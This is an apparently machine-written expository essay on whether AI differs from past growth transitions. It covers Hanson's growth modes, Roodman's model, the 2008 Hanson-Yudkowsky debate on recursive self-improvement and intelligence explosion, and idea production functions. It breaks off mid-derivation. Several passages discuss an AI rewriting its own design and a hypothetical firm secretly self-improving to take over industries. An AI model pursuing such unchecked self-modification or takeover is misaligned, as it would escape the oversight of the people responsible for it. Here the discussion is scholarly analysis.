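# Improving the improver: whether AI differs from every earlier speed-up in growth

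## Past growth transitions and the claim that human minds stayed the same

World output took about a quarter of a million years to double among foragers and about nine centuries among farmers. In recent decades it has doubled every fifteen to twenty years. Several economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used this record to ask whether AI could cause another such jump in growth. Some of them think the record is a poor guide. They argue that farming and industry came from inventions by human brains that did not themselves change, whereas AI could raise the quality of the minds that do the research. Others reply that culture, schooling and scientific institutions had long been raising the quality of human minds. The dispute is about improving the improver, which means raising the ability of whatever does the research rather than adding to its discoveries.

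### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which population or output doubles at a roughly steady rate, and a growth transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one. The best-known figures come from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first written in 1998 and revised in 2000. Hanson started from a series of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated it from population by assuming that income per head stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest entries with newer population estimates that reach back to 2 million BC. The series has 54 data points, and its unit is one person living at subsistence.

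He then looked for a small number of steady exponential curves that would reproduce the series. Simply adding curves together, he needed four. He got a slightly closer fit with three by combining the old mode's output *x* and the new mode's output *y* in a more flexible way:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* = 1, the total is the sum of the modes. A large *a* makes the total switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and a value just above zero spreads the change over a long time. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. He reads the first as a sign that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and the second as a sign that industry and the older economy helped each other.

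| Growth mode | Doubling time, three-curve fit | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doubling time, four-curve fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | 58 years, then 15 years |

No human economy came before foraging, so Hanson measures its speed-up against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He concedes that brain size is not obviously a kind of output and includes it only for reference.

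The fitted curve only approaches the 6.3-year doubling time for industry, and no economist has observed the world economy doubling that fast. Hanson's three-curve fit treats the industrial transition as still under way, with the new mode overtaking the old only in 2020. At that point his formula makes total output grow at the average of the two modes' rates, or one doubling in about twelve and a half years. Actual growth was slower. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Hanson also tested his method using only data up to 1900. The three-curve fit predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, against an actual 37-fold rise, mainly because it put the changeover to industry at about 2060. The four-curve fit, which he likes less, predicted 35-fold. The estimated doubling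 time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concludes that the method is less reliable on dates than on growth rates.

Hanson's 2008 article for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, uses rounder numbers: a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years, with jumps of about 250-fold and 60-fold. These are safer to use.

Hanson then asked what a further transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each past speed-up gave him a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The 2008 article gives a range of a week to a month, although jumps of 60-fold to 250-fold from its 15-year doubling time would give three weeks to three months. Hanson is more guarded in the abstract of his December 2000 version, where he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.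 Two or three past jumps are a very small sample, and the oldest part of the series rests on a couple of population estimates.

Some economists doubt that separate modes exist at all. David Roodman, who wrote his paper while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, models growth as one continuous acceleration in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

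If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BC, so a tenfold rise in output would multiply the growth rate by about three and a half. On suitable axes, the farming and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations" around a straight line. The equation also predicts infinite output in finite time, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast. The theory fits the last two centuries poorly, because output per head in the leading economies grew at a nearly constant rate. Hanson had fitted a simpler accelerating curve to his own data, with an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for his three modes. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that growth was much faster in the industrial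 era, but leaves open whether this came from a new mode or from continuous acceleration.

The choice between these pictures affects how much growth has to be explained without any change in human minds. In the continuous picture, growth speeds up because a larger population produces more ideas and everyone can use each idea, so no individual has to become a better thinker. Acceleration by itself is therefore no evidence that minds improved. The idea production function, an equation linking technical progress to research effort, makes this point precise.

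### The argument from unchanged minds

The idea that AI might break the pattern is older than Hanson's figures. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, traces the idea of a technological singularity to this passage.

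Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the thought into a claim about history in blog posts of 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Earlier speed-ups in growth came from what human brains discovered, for example how to raise crops and how to build engines.
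2. The brains that made the discoveries stayed the same. Yudkowsky remarks that people today have the same brain structures as the first farmers.
3. Engineers can redesign an AI system, and AI systems can do part of the redesigning.
4. So the record of past transitions, all of which took place with unchanged brains, may not predict the next one.

The premise that brains stayed the same covers the transitions to farming and industry, but not the start of the foraging mode some two million years ago, which in Hanson's own account followed a long period of brain growth. The premise is also only about brains, while the ability to do research depends on much else, including what people have learned, what tools they have and who else is working on the problem. A critic can accept step 2 and still hold that people in 1900 were far better at finding things out than people in 5000 BC.

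The conclusion depends on Yudkowsky's distrust of any trend extrapolated past a change in the causes that produced it. His example is Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing power. All the data for it come from "a domain of human neurons running at the same speed", and he expects faster progress if minds a million times quicker take over from human engineers. He adds that he can predict only the direction of the change, not a doubling time. A later blog post, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, makes the same complaint, arguing that nobody would use the usual length of economic transitions to estimate the damage from a 100-megaton bomb on New York. It also argues that Hanson gives no rule for when such trends apply.

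Even granting all this, step 4 does not establish that the next transition will be faster, because a record that fails to predict it could either overestimate or underestimate its speed. A faster transition needs a separate argument, and Yudkowsky bases one on his idea of a protected level, a part of the designing process that its own products do not rewrite. Hanson disputes that argument.

Hanson also gives a reason to expect rapid growth from AI even without better minds. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so labour is the scarce input. Machines that merely matched human workers could be built much faster than people can be raised and trained, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Faster growth would also pay for more work on computers. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says this forecast does not depend on how quickly machine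 intelligence increases. If he is right, AI could bring the largest growth transition so far mainly by adding workers, not by improving the improver.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Step 2 has a strong and a weak version, and people who argue about it often switch between them. The strong version is that no earlier transition improved the improver at all. The weak version is that earlier improvements did happen but were small, slow or impossible to repeat.

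Yudkowsky's 2008 post contains both the strong and the weak claim. He describes the history of life on Earth as one of optimizers, his word for processes that search for good designs, "spinning their wheels at a constant rate". Taken alone, that is the strong claim. But he then says that a few changes, such as science, did feed back into the search process and start a new epoch, and he calls the effect of writing and science on the brain "comparatively shallow". His considered position is the weak claim, which is the one worth testing, since a single clear case of better research methods would refute the strong one.

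The weak claim is harder to refute because it has three parts, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

Yudkowsky imagines a series of drugs that each add five IQ points and guesses, without offering a calculation, that the world economy might then double in about seven years instead of fifteen. The guess shows that he expects a modest improvement in minds to produce a modest change in growth, and that his more dramatic expectations apply only to an AI that can rework its entire design.

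Improvements differ in how quickly they arrive and spread. A better way of teaching may take a generation before its pupils are designing the next one. Software can change within days, although training and testing a new AI system takes longer.

Repeated improvement probably matters most for growth. If one reform makes researchers 50% more productive and then has no further effect, their rate of discovery rises by 50% and stays there. If researchers instead keep becoming 10% more productive each year, they overtake the first group in the fifth year and have more than doubled their original productivity by the end of the eighth. In recursive self-improvement, a system uses its ability to raise that same ability, and each gain makes the next one possible. Whether a real process can keep improving this way is an empirical question, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

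### Four questions for each case

Arguments about whether some past change "really" improved the improver tend to go round in circles, because the word covers changes of several sorts. Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. **What improved?** The candidates are the brain itself, learned skill, the organisation of research, its tools, and the number of people doing it. An increase in numbers adds improvers without improving any of them.
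2. **Who or what made the change?** Natural selection altered human brains without any researcher intending it. A scientific society, by contrast, is the work of people who do research themselves.
3. **Could the improved researchers repeat the step, and how long did a round take?** This separates a one-off gain from a loop, and a loop of centuries from a loop of months.
4. **Did growth speed up afterwards?** Dates matter here, and for prehistory they are poor. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, so no one can line up a change in toolmaking with a change in growth to within tens of thousands of years.

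Farming sped up growth some 250-fold, the largest jump between successive modes in Hanson's account, yet no one has pointed to an improvement in the individual brain that came with it. Yudkowsky thinks farming raised the number of brains perhaps a hundredfold and, if anything, left each one slightly worse off, because early farmers ate badly. The organisation of work improved later, once surplus food could support cities and specialists. Farmers brought about the shift themselves by accumulating know-how about plants and animals. The larger population could then find further improvements, so the step was repeatable to a degree, but each round took centuries, with population doubling about every nine hundred years.

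## The 2008 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Their dispute began there in June as an argument about forecasting method. By December they were arguing about whether an AI that improves itself would differ in kind from a civilisation that improves itself.

### Forecasting from past transitions

On 20 June Hanson posted "Outside View of Singularity". Taking an outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while taking an inside view means starting from the details of the case at hand. Psychologists have found that the outside view often does better. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished.

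Hanson treated growth in the same way. He added animal brains, which appeared about 600 million years ago, to the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, and called all four "singularities". He then projected the next one from their doubling times, as before. He also predicted that people would find excuses to call the next transition an exception, as enthusiasts for the dot-com economy had done. Yudkowsky later quoted and attacked these passages in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

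Yudkowsky's first answer was a dialogue in which Plato argues that death is like sleep and that souls therefore live on in Hades. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, he argued directly that engineers who know the exact laws governing an aircraft can trust an inside view, while managers of software projects do better with an outside view because they have many similar projects to compare. He thought neither method works well for a strange new phenomenon such as self-improving AI, where only weak, qualitative predictions are possible.

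He also listed four differences, any one of which he thought enough to stop anyone reading AI's doubling time off the human economy:

- self-improvement that reaches the whole of the designing process, which he called "fully wraparound"
- thought at the speed of transistors
- molecular manufacturing, or building things to atomic precision
- the power of one mind to build another with chosen motives.

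Only the item on self-improvement concerns improving the improver. Faster thought would add research effort even if no mind became any better at research.

Hanson did not accept that self-improvement was new. In his view, progress has always consisted largely of accumulating better processes for self-improvement, so an advance in self-improvement would continue the old system rather than replace it. He also saw no sharp point past which comparisons become useless, since two things need only one useful abstraction in common to be compared, and he thought Yudkowsky undervalued the abstractions of social science. One reader commented that people already improve their ability to improve, since someone who overcomes a bias gets better at spotting ways to overcome the next one, yet nothing extraordinary seemed to have come of it. Another commenter offered "Human civilization" as a counterexample.

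### Object level, meta level and the protected brain

Yudkowsky set out his full argument on 23 June in "Optimization and the Singularity", which he and Hanson retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* in their 2013 collection. He starts with the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Putting a car's parts together at random would almost certainly not produce a working car. Natural selection and human intelligence both find designs as improbable as a working car, so Yudkowsky treats both as optimizers.

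He then separates the designs (the object level) from the process that does the designing (the meta level). Before there were humans, cats and dinosaurs belonged to the object level, while the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection belonged to the meta level. A cat's anatomy is vastly more complicated than that cycle, but cats do not alter it. Each new adaptation makes further adaptations possible, so progress can speed up while selection works exactly as before. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to be near better ones but the jumper's legs never change.

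Selection is therefore a protected level, and Yudkowsky thinks the human brain plays the same part in the history of technology. People can write down a rule of reasoning without being able to build it into their own brains. His example is Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Inventing it did not make its inventor a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He also says no training can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, which he takes as proof that a few genetic quirks outweigh a century of self-help books. The comparison concerns individuals, not communities of researchers.

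Yudkowsky admits exceptions such as sex, which changed selection itself by recombining genes from two parents, so useful mutations no longer had to arise in a single line of descent. He counts cells and DNA as similar changes, and writing and science as their human counterparts. These changes were rare and, by a programmer's standards, simple, but he says that each time one occurred "everything proceeds faster from there".

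An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no protected level of this kind. Its machine code, and eventually the laws of physics, would still be fixed, but neither does any designing. Yudkowsky expects a weak system to achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but thinks one that fully understood its own design could make itself better at making further improvements. He answers the objection that each equal step might need exponentially more rewriting by arguing that the evolution of human brains shows no such pattern.

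Yudkowsky thought the old growth curves would remain a fair guide for the drugs, which would each add five IQ points, because they would change the protected level only slightly. He objected that Hanson gave the same doubling time, about a month, whichever invention came next. He thought a month must be far too short for the drugs and far too long for a self-rewriting AI.

### Hanson's test against history

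Hanson replied the same day on Overcoming Bias, in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He explained that his forecast was unconditional. It covered whatever innovation came next, and he did not claim that every innovation would have the same effect. He also pointed out that neither of them had said full AI would be the next big innovation. Since Yudkowsky relied on a new and untested theory, Hanson thought that anyone not yet persuaded by it could reasonably use Hanson's estimate.

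He then derived predictions from the theory that changes at the meta level drive growth. The start of natural selection and the start of human culture should coincide with the largest accelerations on record. Cells, sex, writing and science should coincide with smaller ones, and ordinary inventions with the smallest.

Hanson tried this first on the fossil record. One standard list of its most dramatic events has five, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. By his count, perhaps two of the five were changes of the same kind as cells and sex, and none marked a new optimizer such as human culture. He conceded that the record is poor. One reader objected that humans are easy to find in it, since the large mammals of North America disappeared around the time people arrived.

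Hanson had better data for the last three transitions, and found that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts. If the arrival of minds with culture was the deepest change of the three, it should have raised growth rates by far the most. This similarity is Hanson's best evidence, though his figure for the first jump depends on the doubtful comparison with animal brain size.

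Hanson also disputed the causes. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers, so he found it more plausible that farming led to writing. He attributed farming to accumulated know-how about plants and animals, which at some point became enough for people to live in one place. Scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect, so he guessed that the key to industry was the formation of networks of "science-like specialists", which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

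That last guess partly supports Yudkowsky. A network of specialists changes how people organise research, so it improves the improver in the sense used here, though it alters no one's brain. On industry, the two men disagree about the order of events. Hanson thinks economic growth came first and produced better-organised inquiry. This fits his general account of growth, which Econlib (2008) quoted from his magazine article of that month. In that account, innovators slow down as they use up the easy ideas, and speed up as a larger economy lets them explore more ideas.

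Hanson's last argument, which bears most directly on AI, was that a system with full power to change its own meta level might have nothing like the wisdom to make useful changes. Anyone with access to a program's source code can alter any line of it, but most arbitrary alterations would make the program worse. An innovation that supplied only the power to self-modify might therefore be minor.

### What growth figures fail to measure

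Yudkowsky commented that Hanson had overinterpreted him, and that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. He thought the discovery that sowing seeds makes plants grow had no direct importance for optimization. It mattered only later, because it led to more brains and to cities, where people invented writing. He therefore agreed with Hanson on the order of farming and writing. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change at the meta level to cause a great acceleration, if past accelerations did not generally come from such changes.

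Yudkowsky replied in November, after the two had resumed the argument. In "Observing Optimization" he argued that growth figures measure the wrong thing. He wanted to track how fast a process finds better designs, which population or output may not show. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is limited, the new wolves will replace the old ones and the total number of wolves will fall. Better weapons may likewise spread through human societies without making them larger. He also recalled an investor's complaint that in some industries customers capture the whole gain from a cheaper process, so the firms that pay for it earn almost nothing extra.

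He would rather measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one, or how much complexity a species can maintain against harmful mutations. He expected sex to have made a difference on both measures. He thought that whether this difference should show up in fossils was a hard question, and one on which biologists disagree.

If growth figures cannot count against the theory because too many steps lie between better designs and higher output, they cannot count for it either. Hanson commented that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he would need other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how precise the theory's predictions had to be. Predicting a doubling time would require a close fit to data, but he only wanted to know whether progress would fall within the narrow range that allows a gradual transition.

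His abstractions ran into trouble of their own in another post of the same day, "Life's Story Continues". There he divided the speed of progress into three factors:

- *slope*: how many good improvements lie within reach
- *resources*: for example, the size of a population or the amount of computing power
- *efficiency*: how well the process uses those resources.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, a change at the meta level raises efficiency. He judged that the first cells mostly opened up new designs, which is a matter of slope, and called it a matter of taste whether they also changed the meta level. When he reached DNA, he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. If the boundary is unclear for cells and DNA, the claim that a self-rewriting AI would cross it in a way that science did not needs a more careful definition of the meta level.

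That month Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to keep its tools secret, let them improve one another and then take over most industries. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon die down, and he thinks no more than three in history have lastingly changed the world's growth rate. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that UberTool's plan had any chance, and offered the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. He also asked why anyone should find the story more believable when the company is a single AI.

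### Five levels and a feedback loop

By 30 November Hanson was asking for the main argument. He summarised Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from much stupider than people to much smarter in under a week, because an AI can change its basic mental architecture and people cannot. Hanson agreed that architecture can affect growth rates, but he found the speed hard to believe, with doublings perhaps an hour apart, far outside past trends. He also doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could capture what different AIs can do.

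Yudkowsky responded on 1 December with "Recursive Self-Improvement". To show what was new, he divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels. For a bridge, natural selection built brains, brains developed science, scientists worked out gravity, and engineers used that knowledge to build the bridge.

| Level | What it covers | Yudkowsky's view of its history in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection, at a roughly constant strength |
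| Cognitive | The brain's own workings, mostly hidden from introspection | Improved over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out, such as scientific method | Large advances that sometimes led to others |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Grew roughly exponentially |
| Object level | Particular tasks, such as building a bridge | Grew exponentially or faster |

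Yudkowsky concedes much of the view that people had already improved the improver. Science and professional specialisation, he writes, "changed the exponents of our progress". But he places those changes at the metaknowledge level, which he thinks people overrate because it is the level they can see. To show how much the hidden cognitive level matters, he points out that explaining the experimental method to a chimpanzee cannot turn it into a scientist.

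In an AI the top and bottom levels could become the same. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary task for the AI, like writing a chess program. But if the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself, and its object-level work then changes the mind that does the next task.

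He illustrates the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest will have received $30 after three years. Now let the owner buy more bonds with it. If the first bond cost $100, the gain after three years is $33.10, which is hardly different. After thirty years, though, it is about $1,645 instead of $300. Yudkowsky writes the change as a step from

y = f(t)

to

dy/dt = f(y)

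where *y* is what the process has produced and *t* is time. In the first equation output depends only on how much time has passed. In the second, the speed of growth depends on how much there already is. Take *f* to be multiplication by a constant *m*. The first equation is then y = m·t, a straight line, while the second is dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky does not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He uses them to explain why he does not expect past trends to continue, since "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

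Yudkowsky then argues that human progress came from a long chain of such processes, with a constant level at the top. When an AI joins the end of the chain to its beginning, the result "should either flatline or blow up". He thinks a steady pace that people could keep up with would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compares hitting it to flying through a keyhole. He gives two examples of a flatline. A compiler, which translates and speeds up other programs, can speed itself up once, perhaps by 50%, and never again. EURISKO, built by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress.

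### Testing the claim with one equation

A simple family of equations shows how much room there is between a flatline and an explosion. Let the speed of progress depend on a power of what the process has already achieved:

dy/dt = y^a

The exponent *a* measures the strength of the feedback. At *a* = 0 there is none, and at *a* = 1 a process that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Starting from *y* = 1, the solutions are these:

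| Exponent *a* | Solution | Value at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 1 + t | 11 |
| 1/2 | y = (1 + t/2)^2 | 36 |
| 0.9 | y = (1 + t/10)^10 | 1,024 |
| 1 | y = e^t | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | y = 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | infinite |
| 2 | y = 1/(1 − t) | infinite since *t* = 1 |

Every row except the first contains the feedback loop that Yudkowsky describes, but only an exponent above 1 produces an explosion in the strict sense. With *a* = 1/2, the process improves itself forever and grows quadratically, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, from 100% per unit of time at the start to about 17% at *t* = 10. No exponent in the table produces a flatline, which happens only if the process runs out of improvements, as EURISKO did. The range of exponents from 0 to 1 is also too wide to call a keyhole.

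So the claim needs a further premise, possibly one about time, because the equation does not fix the length of a unit. With *a* = 1/2, a hundredfold improvement takes 18 units. If a unit is a day, the explosion would last less than three weeks, but if it is a year, people would have 18 years to adjust. Part of Yudkowsky's confidence rests on machines working much faster than neurons, but that would be true even without self-improvement.

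The other possibility is a premise about the exponent, which the five levels suggest. Suppose that human knowledge grew exponentially while brains stayed the same, so that *a* was already 1. Suppose also that knowledge now improves minds, with a 1% gain in knowledge raising mental ability by 0.1%. The speed of progress becomes y^0.1 × y, or y^1.1, and *y* becomes infinite at *t* = 10. Any positive feedback, however small, would make *y* infinite at some finite time. If *a* was only 1/2 with unchanged minds, a 1% gain in knowledge would have to raise mental ability by more than 0.5% to have this effect.

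Yudkowsky's evidence that *a* was already 1 is weak. A growing population helped knowledge grow, as his remarks on farming acknowledge, so the historical record does not show what a fixed number of unchanged minds would have achieved. In a postscript to the original post on Overcoming Bias, he also backed away from the claim that knowledge grows exponentially, admitting that he had borrowed it from the futurist Ray Kurzweil without thinking it through. He wrote that resources grow exponentially because people reinvest them, but he was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history. He acknowledged that his conclusion could also fail if deliberate redesign met diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, but he thought this unlikely and took the hominid record as evidence against it.

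### Readers' objections

Several readers denied that the feedback loop was new. Tim Tyler argued that computers had long helped to design their successors, doing more of the work each time, and that culture had been feeding back into thinking for much longer. Another commenter argued that people don't think with bare brains but "soak them in culture" and then add machinery, so anyone who watches only the neurons will miss the part that is changing. Yudkowsky had already addressed this objection in the post, insisting that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code are different things, whatever their effects turn out to be. That distinction is sound, but it does not show that the older loop was weak. Another reader, Pearson, pointed out that brains do rewire themselves, for instance in blind people who read braille. Yudkowsky replied that by constant brains he meant constant rules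 for learning.

Tyler also claimed that brains had long helped to make brains through mate choice. When people choose intelligent partners, intelligence influences the next generation's genes. Yudkowsky thought this silly. He wrote that no cavewoman ever chose a man because she foresaw that a slight mutation in his visual cortex would open the way to later ones. Mate choice adds selection pressure on some traits, but evolution remains as blind as before. Another reader observed that a woman could choose only among the men whom natural selection had supplied, and might well be choosing them for being funny. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, and a later commenter who defended the role of mate choice nearly conceded the point, writing that intelligence had long acted as a selector and that intelligent design will be new.

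A reader named Goetz objected that knowledge compounds only as it spreads into new fields. Within a single field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, he argued that returns are logarithmic, because each equal step takes a multiple of the effort of the step before. By his reasoning, an AI that kept working only on improving itself would also get logarithmic returns.

Yudkowsky answered that history had nearly ruled out such a law for minds, and asked what else could act as a brake. He saw governments and bureaucracies as the brakes on human growth, and blamed them on stupidity and conflicting interests that an AI would not share. On logarithmic returns, he replied that chess programs needed exponential gains in speed to rise steadily through the rankings, whereas human players improved roughly in step with their training. He concluded that a mind that grasps the regularities in a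 problem can escape the logarithmic returns of brute-force search. The exchange ended with a later comment demanding that Yudkowsky provide worked equations with specific numbers if he wanted to call an explosion almost inevitable.

With logarithmic returns to research, a self-improving AI's progress could speed up, slow down or hold steady. Suppose that each step takes ten times as much research as the one before. If each step also makes the AI ten times faster at research, the steps arrive at an even pace. A larger gain in speed makes them come faster and faster, and a smaller one makes them slow down. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the research needed for each step grows and how much each step speeds up the AI's research. Neither Goetz nor Yudkowsky had measured these.

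Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked whether "write a better memory algorithm" is a well-defined task. He noted that storage might improve while retrieval got worse, and he expected significant improvements to few standard algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge changes by that. He conceded that without such insight, human programmers would have to keep the system improving.

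Someone else asked whether changing the genes that build the brain would count as the same kind of recursion. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because people understand so little about how genes shape brains and each round takes about 18 years. Still, he thought the effect on society of a generation with an average IQ of 140 "might be well-nigh inconceivable". That would be a huge change by ordinary human standards, though not an intelligence explosion. A reader, Ben, pointed out that even a 5% gain per generation compounds. At that rate, ability doubles in about 14 generations, or some 250 years. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be humanity's path if computers were not going to get there first. On this view, biological minds could in principle also improve themselves repeatedly, and an AI's main advantage would be doing so faster and more thoroughly.

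### Architecture or accumulated knowledge

In a comment on the December post, Hanson wrote that new growth channels had opened up further channels before, so the question was how closely those cases resembled an AI that improves its own architecture. Yudkowsky called it a weak response to choose an abstraction too coarse to describe the feedback loop and then extrapolate from a past without one. In his later LessWrong post he named the practice "reference class tennis". Hanson could group self-improving AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky could group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and each would get the forecast he already favoured. Hanson answered in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion. He suggested that they compare the track records of their abstractions, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and ask what each one leaves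 out.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed more concretely on 1 December, about EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Hanson noted that Lenat himself had concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and that architecture is overrated. Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, a vast store of common-sense facts entered by hand. Hanson argued that if Lenat was right, an AI would gain much less from redesigning itself than Yudkowsky supposed.

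Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was fake. He said that if its English words were replaced with random symbols, it could do almost nothing. Hanson objected that replacing the words in a human conversation would ruin it too.

Whether ability comes mostly from a compact design or from a large amount of acquired detail matters a good deal for improving the improver. A better design can be copied as soon as it is found, but a system that needs detail has to gather it piece by piece, as human culture did. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies how advanced AI might arrive, Hanson could change his mind if he saw evidence of large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

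## More researchers or better researchers in growth models

Hanson expected AI to speed up growth mainly by adding workers, while Yudkowsky expected it to produce better minds. The idea production function, in the standard form that economists use, has room for both:

dA/dt = δ(qL)^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, which determines how much people can produce from given land, labour and machines, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves.
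- *L* is researcher numbers.
- *q* is researcher quality, the research effort one researcher supplies relative to a baseline researcher.
- *λ* is the duplication exponent. When it is below 1, researchers repeat one another's work, and doubling the effort less than doubles progress.
- *β* is idea difficulty, or how fast further progress gets harder as technology advances.
- *δ* is a constant that sets the scale.

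### Where the terms come from

The American economist Paul Romer supplied the simplest version. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as a growing stock of designs. In his account, a researcher's output of new designs equals a constant times the researcher's human capital times the number of existing designs. Adding up all researchers gives

dA/dt = δHA

where *H* is the human capital at work in research, which Romer counts in years of education and training. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. *H* already combines numbers and quality, since a country can raise it by training more engineers or by training each one for longer.

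Romer separates human capital (*H*) from technology (*A*) because they differ in how they can be used and accumulated. Any number of people can use a design at once, and it remains usable after its inventor dies. A person can use their ability to add in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person takes as much work as teaching the first. People also have a limited number of years for learning, and their skills are lost when they die. Human capital per person therefore has a ceiling, while technology can keep growing.

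In his example, a college-educated engineer today has the same human capital as one who worked a century earlier, but invents more because other people have solved a hundred years' worth of design problems since then. By this accounting, the improver has not improved, although each engineer achieves more. If a modern engineer's knowledge of experimental method counted as part of the engineer's ability, some of that gain would go into *q* instead.

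Romer conceded that he had assumed unbounded growth more than derived it. With β = 0, doubling the level of technology doubles every researcher's output, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, and more researchers make it grow faster. Kremer (1993) reports in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that the economist Charles Jones objected that productivity growth had not risen in the decades after the Second World War. Jones therefore let the exponent on *A* differ from 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this version in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and credit it to a 1995 paper by Jones.

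Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *g*:

g = δ(qL)^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain in technology as the level of technology rises. If β = 3, each doubling of technology cuts that gain to an eighth of its previous size.

The value of λ is also unsettled. Kremer mentions that duplicated work could put it below 1. He also cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who noticed that inventions cluster in cities and argued that people in larger populations specialise more and learn more from one another. These effects would push λ above 1.

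### Kremer's loop through numbers

Michael Kremer uses the equation to explain the growth of world population since one million BC. He sets λ = 1 and β = 0 and assumes that everyone has the same chance of being "lucky or smart enough" to invent something. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumes that population grows until income per head falls back to a fixed level. Better technology therefore supports more people, more people produce more ideas, and those ideas improve technology.

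The loop implies that population grows at a rate proportional to its size. Kremer found roughly this pattern up to the middle of the twentieth century. He estimates that each additional billion people goes with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. For the 610 million people alive in 1700, that gives 0.32% a year, close to the historical estimate of 0.33% for the next fifty years. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. The rule fails from about 1970, when population growth slowed while population kept rising. Kremer explains this by adding the assumption that people have fewer children once incomes are high enough.

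He also considers the possibility that richer people make better inventors, which would create a feedback loop through the quality of inventors. This loop could not operate over most of history because population growth absorbed the gains from technology, so income per head and each person's chance of inventing something stayed the same. Once population stops absorbing the gains, better technology raises incomes and, on the same assumption, *q*.

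Kremer's loop has a condition of its own. He puts land's share of the economy's total output at about a third, a figure he calls generous, and at that share a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Putting *L* proportional to A^3 into the growth equation gives

g ∝ A^(3λ−β)

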